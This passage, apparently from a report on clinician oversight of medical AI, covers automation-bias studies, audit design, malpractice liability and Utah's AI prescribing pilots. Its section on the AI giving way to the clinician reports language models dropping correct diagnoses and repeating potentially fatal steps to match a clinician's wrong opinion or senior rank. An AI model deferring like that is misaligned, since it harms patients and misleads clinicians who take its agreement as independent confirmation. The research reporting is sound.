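In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians from 13 US states assessed cases of acute respiratory failure with and without AI predictions. Bihorac reports that their diagnostic accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. Also showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used made little difference, as accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026).

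#### Whether clinicians learn from results

Clinicians might still come to distrust a bad AI after seeing how patients fare. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw fictitious patients and decided whether to give each one a fictitious drug. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. After every decision, the physician saw whether the patient had recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

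In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The 105 physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at about 70 out of 100 in the first group and 51 in the second, but the correct rating for both was 50.

The AI's labels affected treatment in a way that made them seem correct. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. A physician who compared the two groups without accounting for treatment would think the AI was right.

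In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other. They rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively, although the correct rating was zero.

The physicians came from an online survey platform and saw only the labels and outcomes. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so it was reasonable to trust it at first. But they didn't correct that trust even though they got a result after every patient. Clinicians in practice get slower and less complete feedback, so their impression that an AI works well is weak evidence that it does.

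#### Whether experience protects them

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study with more encouraging results, published by Xu and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. When the AI was wrong, its explanations reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, but physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced physicians did.

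*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) sensibly concludes that deference depends on the user and the task. It also depends on timing, since even Xu's physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) found that expertise alone did not protect 225 physicians from an AI that steered them wrongly.

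### When the AI gives way to the clinician

Hospitals also buy AI to catch clinicians' mistakes. It can't do that if it just repeats the clinician's opinion, and the clinician may then take its agreement as independent confirmation.

In a randomised trial at Stanford and Microsoft, Everett and colleagues had an AI give 70 US physicians its opinion either before or after they gave theirs. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports a later analysis of 58 cases. Although the AI had instructions to reason independently, its answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it went second, compared with 3% when it went first. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

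To test how a clinician's mistake affects AI, Lopez and colleagues gave 21 versions of eight models a clinician's list of diagnoses that left out the right one. On average, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell. An expert's list raised the average by 20.4 points, partly because the models could copy the answer from it.

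The clinician's wrong list came with harmful next steps, and the models repeated many of them too. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11%.

#### The effect of professional rank

In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models 308 exam-style questions, each with a clinician's answer, and changed only the clinician's stated rank. When its answer differed from the clinician's, Claude Sonnet 5 switched to a medical student's answer 3.5% of the time and to a specialist's 14.4% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 2.0% and 12.8%. Qwen3.7-plus's rate varied less with rank.

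Some deference to specialists makes sense because they are more often right. But the models also followed senior clinicians more often when the advice was wrong, and both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse after a medical student gave them the correct answer than after no answer. Claims about a physician's track record also had an effect. Claude Sonnet 5 switched its answer 16.6% of the time when the prompt said that the physician had been right in all nine earlier cases, compared with 4.1% when the prompt gave no track record.

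Rank is a poor guide to who knows the crucial fact. In Henderson, a nurse had seen the dialysis catheter. Zhu's team didn't test nurses, but an AI that discounts what junior staff say could bring back the problem a good escalation route is meant to solve.

The models changed their answers more in response to reasons than to the speaker's rank. When GPT-4o was wrong, a medical student who gave valid reasons corrected it 58% of the time, compared with 36% for a specialist who gave none. Staff should therefore enter findings and reasons, and the software shouldn't identify the staff member to the model. Persuasive mistakes can still mislead the models, which switched away from about 30% of their correct answers when given plausible but fabricated reasons.

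The safest approach is to have the AI answer before it is given anyone's opinion. Lopez's team recommends this for models that easily change their answers. It suggests limiting models that rarely change theirs to second opinions, because disputing their answers achieves little. If the AI must be given the clinician's view, the team found that adding a statement of uncertainty, such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", recovered the lost diagnoses in three models and kept the benefit of expert input.

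Running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs also helped. It cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%, but removed about a fifth of the helpful ones. Most of these models are older than the ones hospitals would buy now, so hospitals should repeat the test themselves by entering a wrong opinion for cases with known answers.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

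#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The clinician and the AI should each reach an answer before seeing the other's. A hospital can arrange this by having each record an answer separately before the software shows the two together. Bihorac suggests that hospitals ask vendors to demonstrate this process, including what happens when the answers disagree.

Several doctors recommend that clinicians form their own judgment before consulting the AI. Doraiswamy and Benioff describe a Duke University test of an AI that looks for swelling and small bleeds on brain scans. The AI helped expert radiologists find them but also raised false alarms, so the Duke team advised reading the scan carefully before consulting the AI.

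Xu's results support this advice, but other studies have found no gain in accuracy from following it. In the Everett trial, physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that could be due to chance. Bihorac describes another experiment, in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgment first didn't improve their overall accuracy.

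A hospital therefore shouldn't expect this step alone to catch many more errors. It is still worth having where it takes only a few seconds, because it records how often clinicians change their minds after seeing the AI's output.

It may also help trainees keep the skills that checking requires. In a Chinese study that Bihorac summarises, some medical students began with an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning, while others could get answers from the start. A week after losing access, 24.6% of the first group and 14.4% of the second diagnosed a difficult case correctly, compared with 9% of students who never had AI. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that teaching hospitals should consider tools that ask trainees to explain their reasoning before giving them answers.

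#### A blind second reading

A second clinician can judge the case without seeing either the AI's answer or the first clinician's. The breast screening trial ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read mammograms without the AI's result, shows that independent reading is workable and can perform well. The trial didn't test whether a second reader catches errors that an AI has caused.

The number of extra readings needed to catch each missed error depends on how rare those errors are. If an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and the first clinician catches 30 of these errors, 20 remain. A blind second reader who catches 60% of those would find 12 more errors in about 970 extra readings, or one for every 81. If the second reader sees the AI's answer and makes the same mistakes as the first, they may catch almost none of the 20. Blind reading of every case is therefore best kept for decisions where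 an error would do serious harm. For other decisions, blind reading of a random sample is enough to estimate how many errors are getting through.

#### Evidence for and against the AI's answer

Explanations of the AI's answers haven't done much to improve checking. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction and 88.5% accurate when the AI also highlighted the areas behind it. The last increase was not statistically significant. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that an AI's advice influenced 86 intensive care doctors no more when it came with a simple explanation. The doctors' views of how useful the explanations were didn't match their actual effect.

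These explanations showed what the AI had relied on. Listing the findings that count against its answer may work better, though direct trials seem to be lacking. In the myasthenia case, the list would have included the drooping eyelids and the antibodies. Linking every cited fact to its place in the record would also have helped, because the muscle test would have had no link.

A trial does support showing physicians a warning from other AI systems. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating produced by three models from different families and shown with a red, amber or green light. Those who saw these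 cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't show whether the effect came from the benchmark figure or the traffic light. The light would also be harder to use in a clinic, where errors are rarer. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of sound ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights are justified. If only 2% are wrong, just 14% of red lights are justified, and clinicians may learn to ignore them. A hospital could show only the strongest warnings. It should also check how often all the models make the same mistake, because those errors will get a green light.

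#### Protected time

Nobody seems to have run a trial of protected time for checking AI, but an emergency department trial in *Nature Medicine* shows that physicians' use of AI can fall without it (summarised in Yesil, 2026, *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*). The trial followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units, one of which had SHAKED, a decision support system that uses several language models. The share of physicians using SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study, although reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

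Physicians also used the software less as a shift went on. The odds that a physician would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour. At that rate, a physician with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance four hours later.

Yesil attributes the decline in use to fatigue, which is plausible, but physicians may also have been busier late in the shift or had fewer new patients to look up. They were more likely to use SHAKED for radiology consultations, so some of the decline may reflect sensible choices about when to use it. Whatever the cause, a hospital that counts on AI to catch doctors' mistakes has a problem if use drops when tired doctors need help most.

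If an AI makes 60 recommendations a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes two hours. A clinician with 30 minutes can check 15 properly or look at all 60 for half a minute each. The hospital should either pay for the two hours or have the clinician check only the 15 most dangerous recommendations. In that case, it would have to treat the other 45 as autonomous decisions and have the evidence that autonomous AI requires.

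#### Planted test cases

Both Qazi trials used planted errors to measure how well physicians checked, and a hospital can do the same. It can add invented patients to the clinicians' ordinary worklist, with wrong recommendations modelled on mistakes the AI has made. Nobody should alter the advice for a real patient. The software must stop any resulting order from taking effect and reveal the test as soon as the clinician answers. Staff should know that such tests exist but not which cases are tests.

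These tests measure how well clinicians check the AI, but the trials don't show whether the tests also improve checking, because none compared physicians who expected planted errors with others who didn't. The tests also need enough planted errors to give a useful estimate. If a department catches 30 of 40, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is about 60% to 86%. Four cases would show almost nothing about one clinician, so the results are better for judging departments than individuals.

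### Monitoring after launch

Published deployments offer few examples of continuing clinician oversight. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies in which nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI after launch. Some hospitals may have had such oversight without reporting it, so the review doesn't establish the headline's claim that deployment ends oversight.

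Hospitals should first track how often clinicians use the AI. In a trial of an AI stethoscope in 205 NHS practices, some used it less over time because it added steps and didn't fit well with their record software, according to Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds*. Falling use can also distort other measures. If clinicians override 12% of the recommendations they open, and the share they open falls from 68% to 30%, overrides drop from about 8 to 4 per 100 patients, even though the AI and the checking haven't changed. Hospitals should therefore count overrides as a share of the recommendations clinicians opened.

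#### When overrides fall from 12% to 4%

Even the right percentage is ambiguous. If clinicians override 12% of recommendations at launch and 4% a year later, the AI may have improved, or clinicians may have stopped checking. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 recommendations that clinicians saw.

| | At launch | A year later, better AI | A year later, less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
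| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 | 24 | 30 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| All overrides | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 | 6 | 70 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 67% | 60% | 75% |
| Errors expected in a sample of 200 accepted recommendations | 4 or 5 | 1 | 15 |

The override rate is the same in the last two columns, but clinicians accept almost 12 times as many errors in the last one. Reviewing only the overrides would be even more misleading, because a larger share of overrides is right when clinicians check less. In this example, clinicians still catch the obvious mistakes but have stopped questioning the rest.

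The best way to tell the two apart is to have experts review a random sample of accepted recommendations, without knowing what the AI advised. Four other kinds of data help:

- **The AI's accuracy on a fixed set of past cases.** If the vendor hasn't changed the model and its accuracy on these cases is the same, the AI hasn't improved. It may still be right more often because the clinic now sees easier patients, so the hospital should compare the patients too.
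- **Clinicians' first judgments.** If they still disagree with the AI in 12% of cases before seeing its answer but override it in only 4%, they are giving way. If their first disagreements have also fallen to 4%, a better AI is more likely.
- **Planted errors.** In the table, clinicians catch 80% of errors with the better AI and 30% when they check less.
- **Time and clicks.** A median review time that falls from 90 seconds to 10, or a scan that nobody opens, suggests weaker checking. This is the weakest of the four, since experienced clinicians may simply be quicker.

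Both changes can happen together, and a better AI may well cause the decline in checking. If the AI's errors fell from 100 to 50 while the share clinicians caught fell from 80% to 30%, clinicians would accept 35 errors, compared with 20 at launch, and patients would be worse off.

Someone must be responsible for these figures. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* recommends committees from several disciplines, continuing audits and clear accountability, so that legal liability doesn't all fall on frontline physicians. Before launch, such a committee should agree on the minimum share of planted errors that reviewers must catch and the maximum error rate among the recommendations they accept. If results fall outside either limit, the committee can give reviewers more time, send them fewer cases or restrict the AI to less dangerous decisions. If none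 of that works, the hospital should stop counting clinician review as a safeguard and keep the AI only where it would be safe without that review.

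## Liability and records when a clinician follows or overrides AI

A clinician can notice that an AI is probably wrong and follow it anyway, because they expect more blame for overriding a correct warning than for ordering an unnecessary test. If enough clinicians do this, the AI effectively makes decisions that are formally theirs.

### How fear of blame shifts authority

By the formula given earlier, if a missed disease is ten times as bad for the patient as a false alarm, a flag is worth acting on when its chance of being right is above about 9%. A radiologist who thinks a flag has a 5% chance of being right should therefore override it.

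But an unnecessary scan does the radiologist almost no harm, while a missed disease with an AI warning on file could lead to a lawsuit. If that makes a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm for the radiologist, their own threshold is about 1%, and they will order the scan. Over 100 flags like this one, following the AI would prevent 50 units of harm by catching five cases of disease, but cause 95 units through false alarms.

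Fear of blame mostly pushes doctors toward more care. Patients rarely sue over a test that the AI rated unnecessary, so a doctor takes less legal risk by ignoring the AI's reassurance than by ignoring its warnings. In effect, either the doctor or the AI can raise the level of care, but lowering it requires both to agree, even where this rule does more harm than good.

There is little direct evidence of how often fear of blame leads doctors to comply with AI. It doesn't make every doctor comply, since radiologists in the German screening study dismissed nearly three-quarters of the AI's alerts. But that finding may not apply in the US, where most of the research on blame was done, because the German radiologists didn't face American juries.

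### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the main experiment in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. They asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who was being sued after missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* quotes the one question participants answered: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?"

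Each case came in five versions. In one, the radiologist had no AI. In the other four, an AI either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that when the AI had flagged an abnormality that the radiologist rejected, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. About 130 people read each version, so either percentage could easily be off by seven or eight points.

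Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports Bernstein's conclusion that a radiologist who misses something the AI caught could be worse off legally than one who had no AI at all. According to the podcast Code & Cure, radiologists gained little protection when the AI had also missed the abnormality. Using AI may therefore expose radiologists to a new legal risk without much reducing their existing risk.

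#### Telling jurors the AI's error rate

Jurors were less harsh on a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they knew the AI's error rate, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* explains. This makes sense, because someone who assumes the AI is never wrong will see no good reason to disagree with it.

The verdict could depend heavily on which error rate the jury hears. The hypothetical thyroid AI in the first section wrongly flags only 20% of harmless nodules, yet 81% of its flags are wrong. The 81% figure is the relevant one when a doctor has just rejected a flag, and it is much better for the defence. A patient's lawyer would probably prefer to tell the jury that the AI catches 90% of cancers.

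#### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's group and Penn State radiologist Michael Bruno then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affected perceived liability. Their study appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026 (Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026)). In the scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible injury (AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026)).

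About half the participants read a version of the story in which the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. The rest read a version in which the radiologist looked at it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Penn State reports that nearly 75% of the first group found that the radiologist had failed in their duty, compared with about 53% of the second. With 282 participants split about evenly, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

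The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the study shows that a second look reduces blame, not that it catches more bleeds. A hospital may still want double reading to protect its radiologists, but it shouldn't count that protection as a gain in patient safety.

#### How far simulated trials can be trusted

These participants read a short scenario and answered alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and cross-examination, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other. They also have to decide whether the mistake caused the injury. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, though lawyers' expectations about juries influence settlements.

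The percentages also aren't the share of cases that patients would win. Suppose juries of 12 were drawn at random from the two groups in the double-reading study. About 95% of juries would start with a majority for the patient if the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with about 47% if they had read it twice. If most juries followed their initial majority, the effect on verdicts would be about twice as large as the effect on individuals. Good expert testimony for the defence could also eliminate that effect.

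All the scenarios involved serious harm from a missed abnormality. None involved a patient harmed because a doctor acted on a false alarm, so the experiments can't show whether jurors would judge a doctor just as harshly for wrongly following the AI. The experiments are mainly relevant to the US, because in England a judge decides clinical negligence claims without a jury.

### What negligence law asks

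In England, a patient suing for negligence has to prove that the care fell below a reasonable standard and that this probably caused the harm. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor meets that standard by following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The patient in that case suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy, which staff had given without relaxant drugs or physical restraint. The defendants weren't negligent, because medical practice varied at the time and theirs met this test.

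*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that the accepted practice must have a logical basis. A child had died after a doctor failed to put in a breathing tube. The doctor won because the court considered the decision professionally reasonable, but the case allows judges to reject an illogical medical consensus.

In the lung-clot case, Dr Parker would have a good defence under *Bolam* if some responsible physicians would also have monitored the patient, even if most would have given the anticoagulant. Under *Bolitho*, those physicians would need to have weighed the risk of a bleed against the risk of a clot, but neither test depends on whether PE-TER was right.

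#### Whether a doctor must defer to a more accurate AI

Berz argues that better statistics alone don't create a duty to follow an AI. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor in question, and its average may hide poor results for patients like the one being treated. To show negligence, the patient would have to show that the AI's advantage was decisive for that particular doctor and patient, which Berz thinks will rarely be possible.

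A doctor might have to give a clinical reason for departing from the AI's advice if the AI was lawful to use and suitable for the patient, a body such as NICE (which issues national guidance in England) had endorsed it, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. Even then, departing from the advice wouldn't in itself be negligent.

The first part of this argument will get weaker as hospitals collect better data. A hospital that has run a silent trial may know that its AI is right in 70% of its disagreements with clinicians, and a patient's lawyer could ask for that figure. The condition about understanding the recommendation is also questionable, since a good track record may be a better reason to trust an AI than an explanation.

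Berz's article also leaves out generative AI such as ChatGPT, which many clinicians now consult. Berz accepts that the standard can change, and that once most competent doctors rely on an AI for a task, *Bolam* will start to count against those who ignore the AI without a good reason.

#### The standard in the US

State law sets the standard of care in the US. A patient who sues generally has to show, usually with expert witnesses, that the physician failed to provide the care a reasonably competent physician in the same field would have given in the circumstances, and that this caused the harm. Few precedents address how AI changes this. A jury could have to choose between an expert who testifies that competent radiologists take another look when an AI flags a bleed and one who testifies that they ignore most flags because most are wrong.

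Doctors may also have duties towards groups for whom an AI works poorly. The AMA says that a final federal anti-discrimination rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. A doctor who followed a tool despite knowing that it worked poorly for the patient's group would be hard to defend.

### Following or overriding an AI that is right or wrong

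Courts are supposed to judge whether a decision was reasonable when the clinician made it. But a claim requires an injured patient, and whether a patient is injured depends largely on whether the AI was right.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician followed it** | Little risk, unless the treatment caused a complication | Moderate risk, higher if there were signs that the AI was wrong |
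| **Clinician overrode it** | Highest risk, because a warning is on file | Little risk, because the patient avoided the harm |

**If the clinician followed the AI and the AI was right,** the patient can still do badly. If Dr Parker had given the full dose and it had caused a serious bleed, the dispute would probably be about whether she had warned the patient of that risk.

Berz gives the example of a doctor who stops investigating because an AI has failed to flag a brain tumour. If NICE had recommended the tool, following it would normally be reasonable. That defence weakens if the doctor used the AI outside its intended purpose or on a kind of patient for whom nobody had validated it, or if other evidence contradicted it. In the trial with planted errors, a physician who accepted a diagnosis of ALS despite antibodies that pointed to myasthenia gravis would have had little excuse.

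In the mock-jury studies, the clinician overrode the AI and the AI was right. The clinician's best defence in this situation is a specific reason for overriding it that other competent clinicians would accept. The patient also has to show that following the AI would have led to a better outcome. If a thyroid cancer grew so slowly that finding it six months earlier would not have changed the outcome, the claim should fail.

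Clinicians aren't sued for correctly overriding an AI, as when a radiologist ignores a false alarm, so courts see only the overrides that went badly. A hospital should therefore count its correct overrides. If its clinicians are right in 95 of 100 overrides, a jury that hears about only one of the other five gets a misleading picture of how often they are right.

### The dispute over who should be liable

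In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the other proposals would require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A hospital, insurer or technology vendor that required the use of a particular AI would be responsible for any resulting harmful errors.

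The AMA mainly argues that physicians can't control much of what goes wrong. An AI that sorts patients by urgency may misjudge a case without the doctor knowing. Another may give plausible advice based on incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor may be unable to check what data it used. In an issue brief, the AMA accepts that physicians have responsibilities too, but says they shouldn't be expected to prevent AI from harming patients when so much is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It also objects to vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Under such clauses, one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's legal losses.

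Physicians have some reason to worry about getting more than their share of the blame. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They argued that people think the clinician controls the technology, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". But when LaRocco's survey asked prescribers about AI that prescribes, they rated the company, regulator and health system as more responsible, on average, than the clinician.

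#### The case against a shield

The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license US doctors, has put most of the responsibility on physicians. An AMA representative told Law360 that the federation's principles would make the physician solely liable for harm from AI tools. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, was surprised by the emphasis on physicians and suggested that developers, and hospitals that buy or introduce AI badly, should bear some of the liability.

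Developers can argue that they never see the patient and can't stop a doctor from misusing their product. This argument worked in an Alabama wrongful death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The argument is much weaker when doctors have little real power to decide, such as when the hospital requires them to follow the AI or gives them 30 seconds to check it.

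Hospitals generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring the AI systems they build. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has urged the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. AdvaMed's argument is about regulation, but less monitoring would also leave courts with less evidence about who was at fault.

Malpractice insurers and patients' lawyers don't seem to have responded publicly to the AMA's November proposals, but patients have reason to object, because a patient who couldn't sue the doctor might be unable to win against anyone else. Berz notes that an AI's mistake doesn't prove that anyone was careless, since even well-validated systems make mistakes. Control is also often spread over several companies and a hospital, and the model may be impossible to inspect. Compulsory insurance would ensure there was money to pay a successful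 claim, but it wouldn't make the claim easier to prove. Berz suggests that no-fault compensation, which pays injured patients without requiring them to prove negligence, could work better in some areas.

Insurance for developers could also be expensive, because a single software error can harm patients in hundreds of hospitals, while a careless doctor harms one patient at a time. Small companies might struggle to buy enough cover.

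The shield would protect a doctor who followed a faulty AI but apparently not one who overrode a correct AI, because in that case the product didn't injure the patient. The shield would therefore reduce the legal risk of following the AI but not of overriding it, which could shift authority from physicians to AI. That would conflict with the policy the AMA adopted in June 2026, which says AI should be an assistive tool under physician oversight, not an autonomous decision-maker. To fit that policy, a shield would have to cover reasonable overrides too.

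A fairer division would make each party liable for what it could have prevented. The clinician would be liable for careless use of the AI, the developer for faults that a careful user couldn't detect, and the hospital for requiring the AI or leaving the clinician no time to check it. This is close to the AMA's proposal, except that the clinician would have no blanket protection. Until legislatures act, hospitals have to settle much of this in their contracts. Utah's prescribing pilots have their own liability terms.

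### A model record of a disagreement

English courts can hold missing records against the party that should have kept them. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had not done compulsory noise assessments, so the court treated the claimant's evidence more favourably and the employer's with scepticism. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, a missing call log didn't count against the defendant because there was no duty to keep it. Berz thinks the same reasoning could apply to a hospital that fails to keep an AI's output or a note of how the clinician responded.

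The record below uses the lung-clot case, with invented details. It includes an entry on the AI's past accuracy because giving mock jurors error rates made them less harsh.

| Item | Example entry | How it could help in court | How it could hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output and version | 14:10, PE-TER 5.2: full-dose anticoagulant, 84% confidence | Shows exactly what the doctor saw, even if the vendor has since changed the software | Proves that the doctor had a warning |
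| Evidence seen | Scan, kidney tests, stable vital signs, earlier gut bleed (not in PE-TER's input) | Shows that the doctor knew something the AI didn't | Reveals any result that the doctor failed to open |
| AI's past accuracy | Right in 11 of 30 disputes here about patients with an earlier bleed | Counters the belief that the AI is never wrong | Helps the patient's case if the AI usually wins such disputes |
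| Decision | 14:25: no anticoagulant for now. Reassess at 18:00, or at once if oxygen falls | Shows a plan for noticing a mistake | Damaging if nobody reassessed the patient |
| Reason | Small clot, stable patient, high risk of bleeding | Lets experts say whether competent physicians would agree | A factual error or stock phrase suggests carelessness |
| People consulted | On-call haematologist, 14:20, given all of the above, agreed | Evidence that another physician thought the decision reasonable | Damaging if the colleague disagreed or didn't have all the facts |
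| What the doctor told the patient | Both options, their risks and the AI's advice. Patient preferred monitoring | Shows that the patient made an informed choice | Damaging if it omits an option or the patient remembers it differently |

Most of these entries can hurt a clinician who made a poor decision, but leaving them out is rarely safer. The software may have logged its warning, so the court would see the warning without the clinician's reason for rejecting it. The clinician should write the reason at the time, because a justification that first appears after the patient gets worse will look like an excuse. A clinician who later remembers something important should add it as a new entry with its own time and leave the original unchanged.

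The software can automatically record the AI's output, its version and the time, which leaves the clinician a few lines to write. But if clinicians have to explain every override and can accept the AI's advice with one click, even those few lines give a busy clinician another reason to accept. The hospital should instead ask for a record whenever the clinician's first judgment differed from the AI's, whichever they followed in the end. A doctor who gave up a correct diagnosis because of the AI will also need a better explanation than that the AI disagreed.

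Hospitals should keep the AI's logs for as long as the rest of the medical record. The EU's AI Act will require them to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but a patient in England usually has three years to sue after learning of the harm. If the logs are on the vendor's servers, the contract should require the vendor to give the hospital a copy before deleting them.

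## Extending autonomy in stages: Utah's prescribing pilots

A clinician can record a disagreement with an AI only if they see the case. In Utah, several companies have permission to let AI issue prescriptions while physicians check fewer and fewer of them. For example, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and Nolla Health's starts new ones for acne. In both pilots, a physician approves every prescription at first, and the checks become lighter in stages.

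Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months if the regulator for that field agrees. It does this to gather evidence on whether the rule should change. Federal law still applies, and a law professor has asked whether Nolla's system needed FDA review before launch.

### What Doctronic's AI may renew

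The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms. Despite its title, both sides signed it in October 2025. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists 192 drugs, including several blood thinners. Most of the drugs treat common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The state later removed butalbital, a headache drug, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

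Schedule B of the agreement sets out how a renewal works:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software looks up the patient's prescription history in Surescripts. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a clinician.
3. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests.
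4. If guidelines support the renewal, the AI sends it to the pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI.

The AI must escalate to a physician any case that is complex, falls outside the guidelines, contains conflicting information or suggests that the drug may be causing harm. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal to a Doctronic physician.

These triggers are sensible, but two of the limits are vague. The agreement calls for immediate attention to urgent cases but sets no deadline for the rest. It also allows patients only a "limited number" of renewals before they must see a clinician, but doesn't give the number.

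### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the AI has acted |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Other accounts describe the review differently. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians sample only 10% of cases in phase two, which would skip the full review of 1,000 patients. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a review of 250 renewals in each drug class, then of a sample of about 10%.

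The threshold of 250 prescriptions per medication group is a later change. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group now moves to phase two separately, once it reaches that threshold and the office approves.

That is an improvement, because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is little more than one patient per drug. But a group can still be too broad. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, and one of them contains both aspirin and the much riskier apixaban and rivaroxaban. If the new groups follow those classes, the AI could qualify to renew apixaban without prior approval after 250 prescriptions that were mostly for aspirin.

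The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI. The AI office can refuse to let the company move to the next phase, but nobody has set minimum results, in the agreement or elsewhere.

### Reporting, liability and termination

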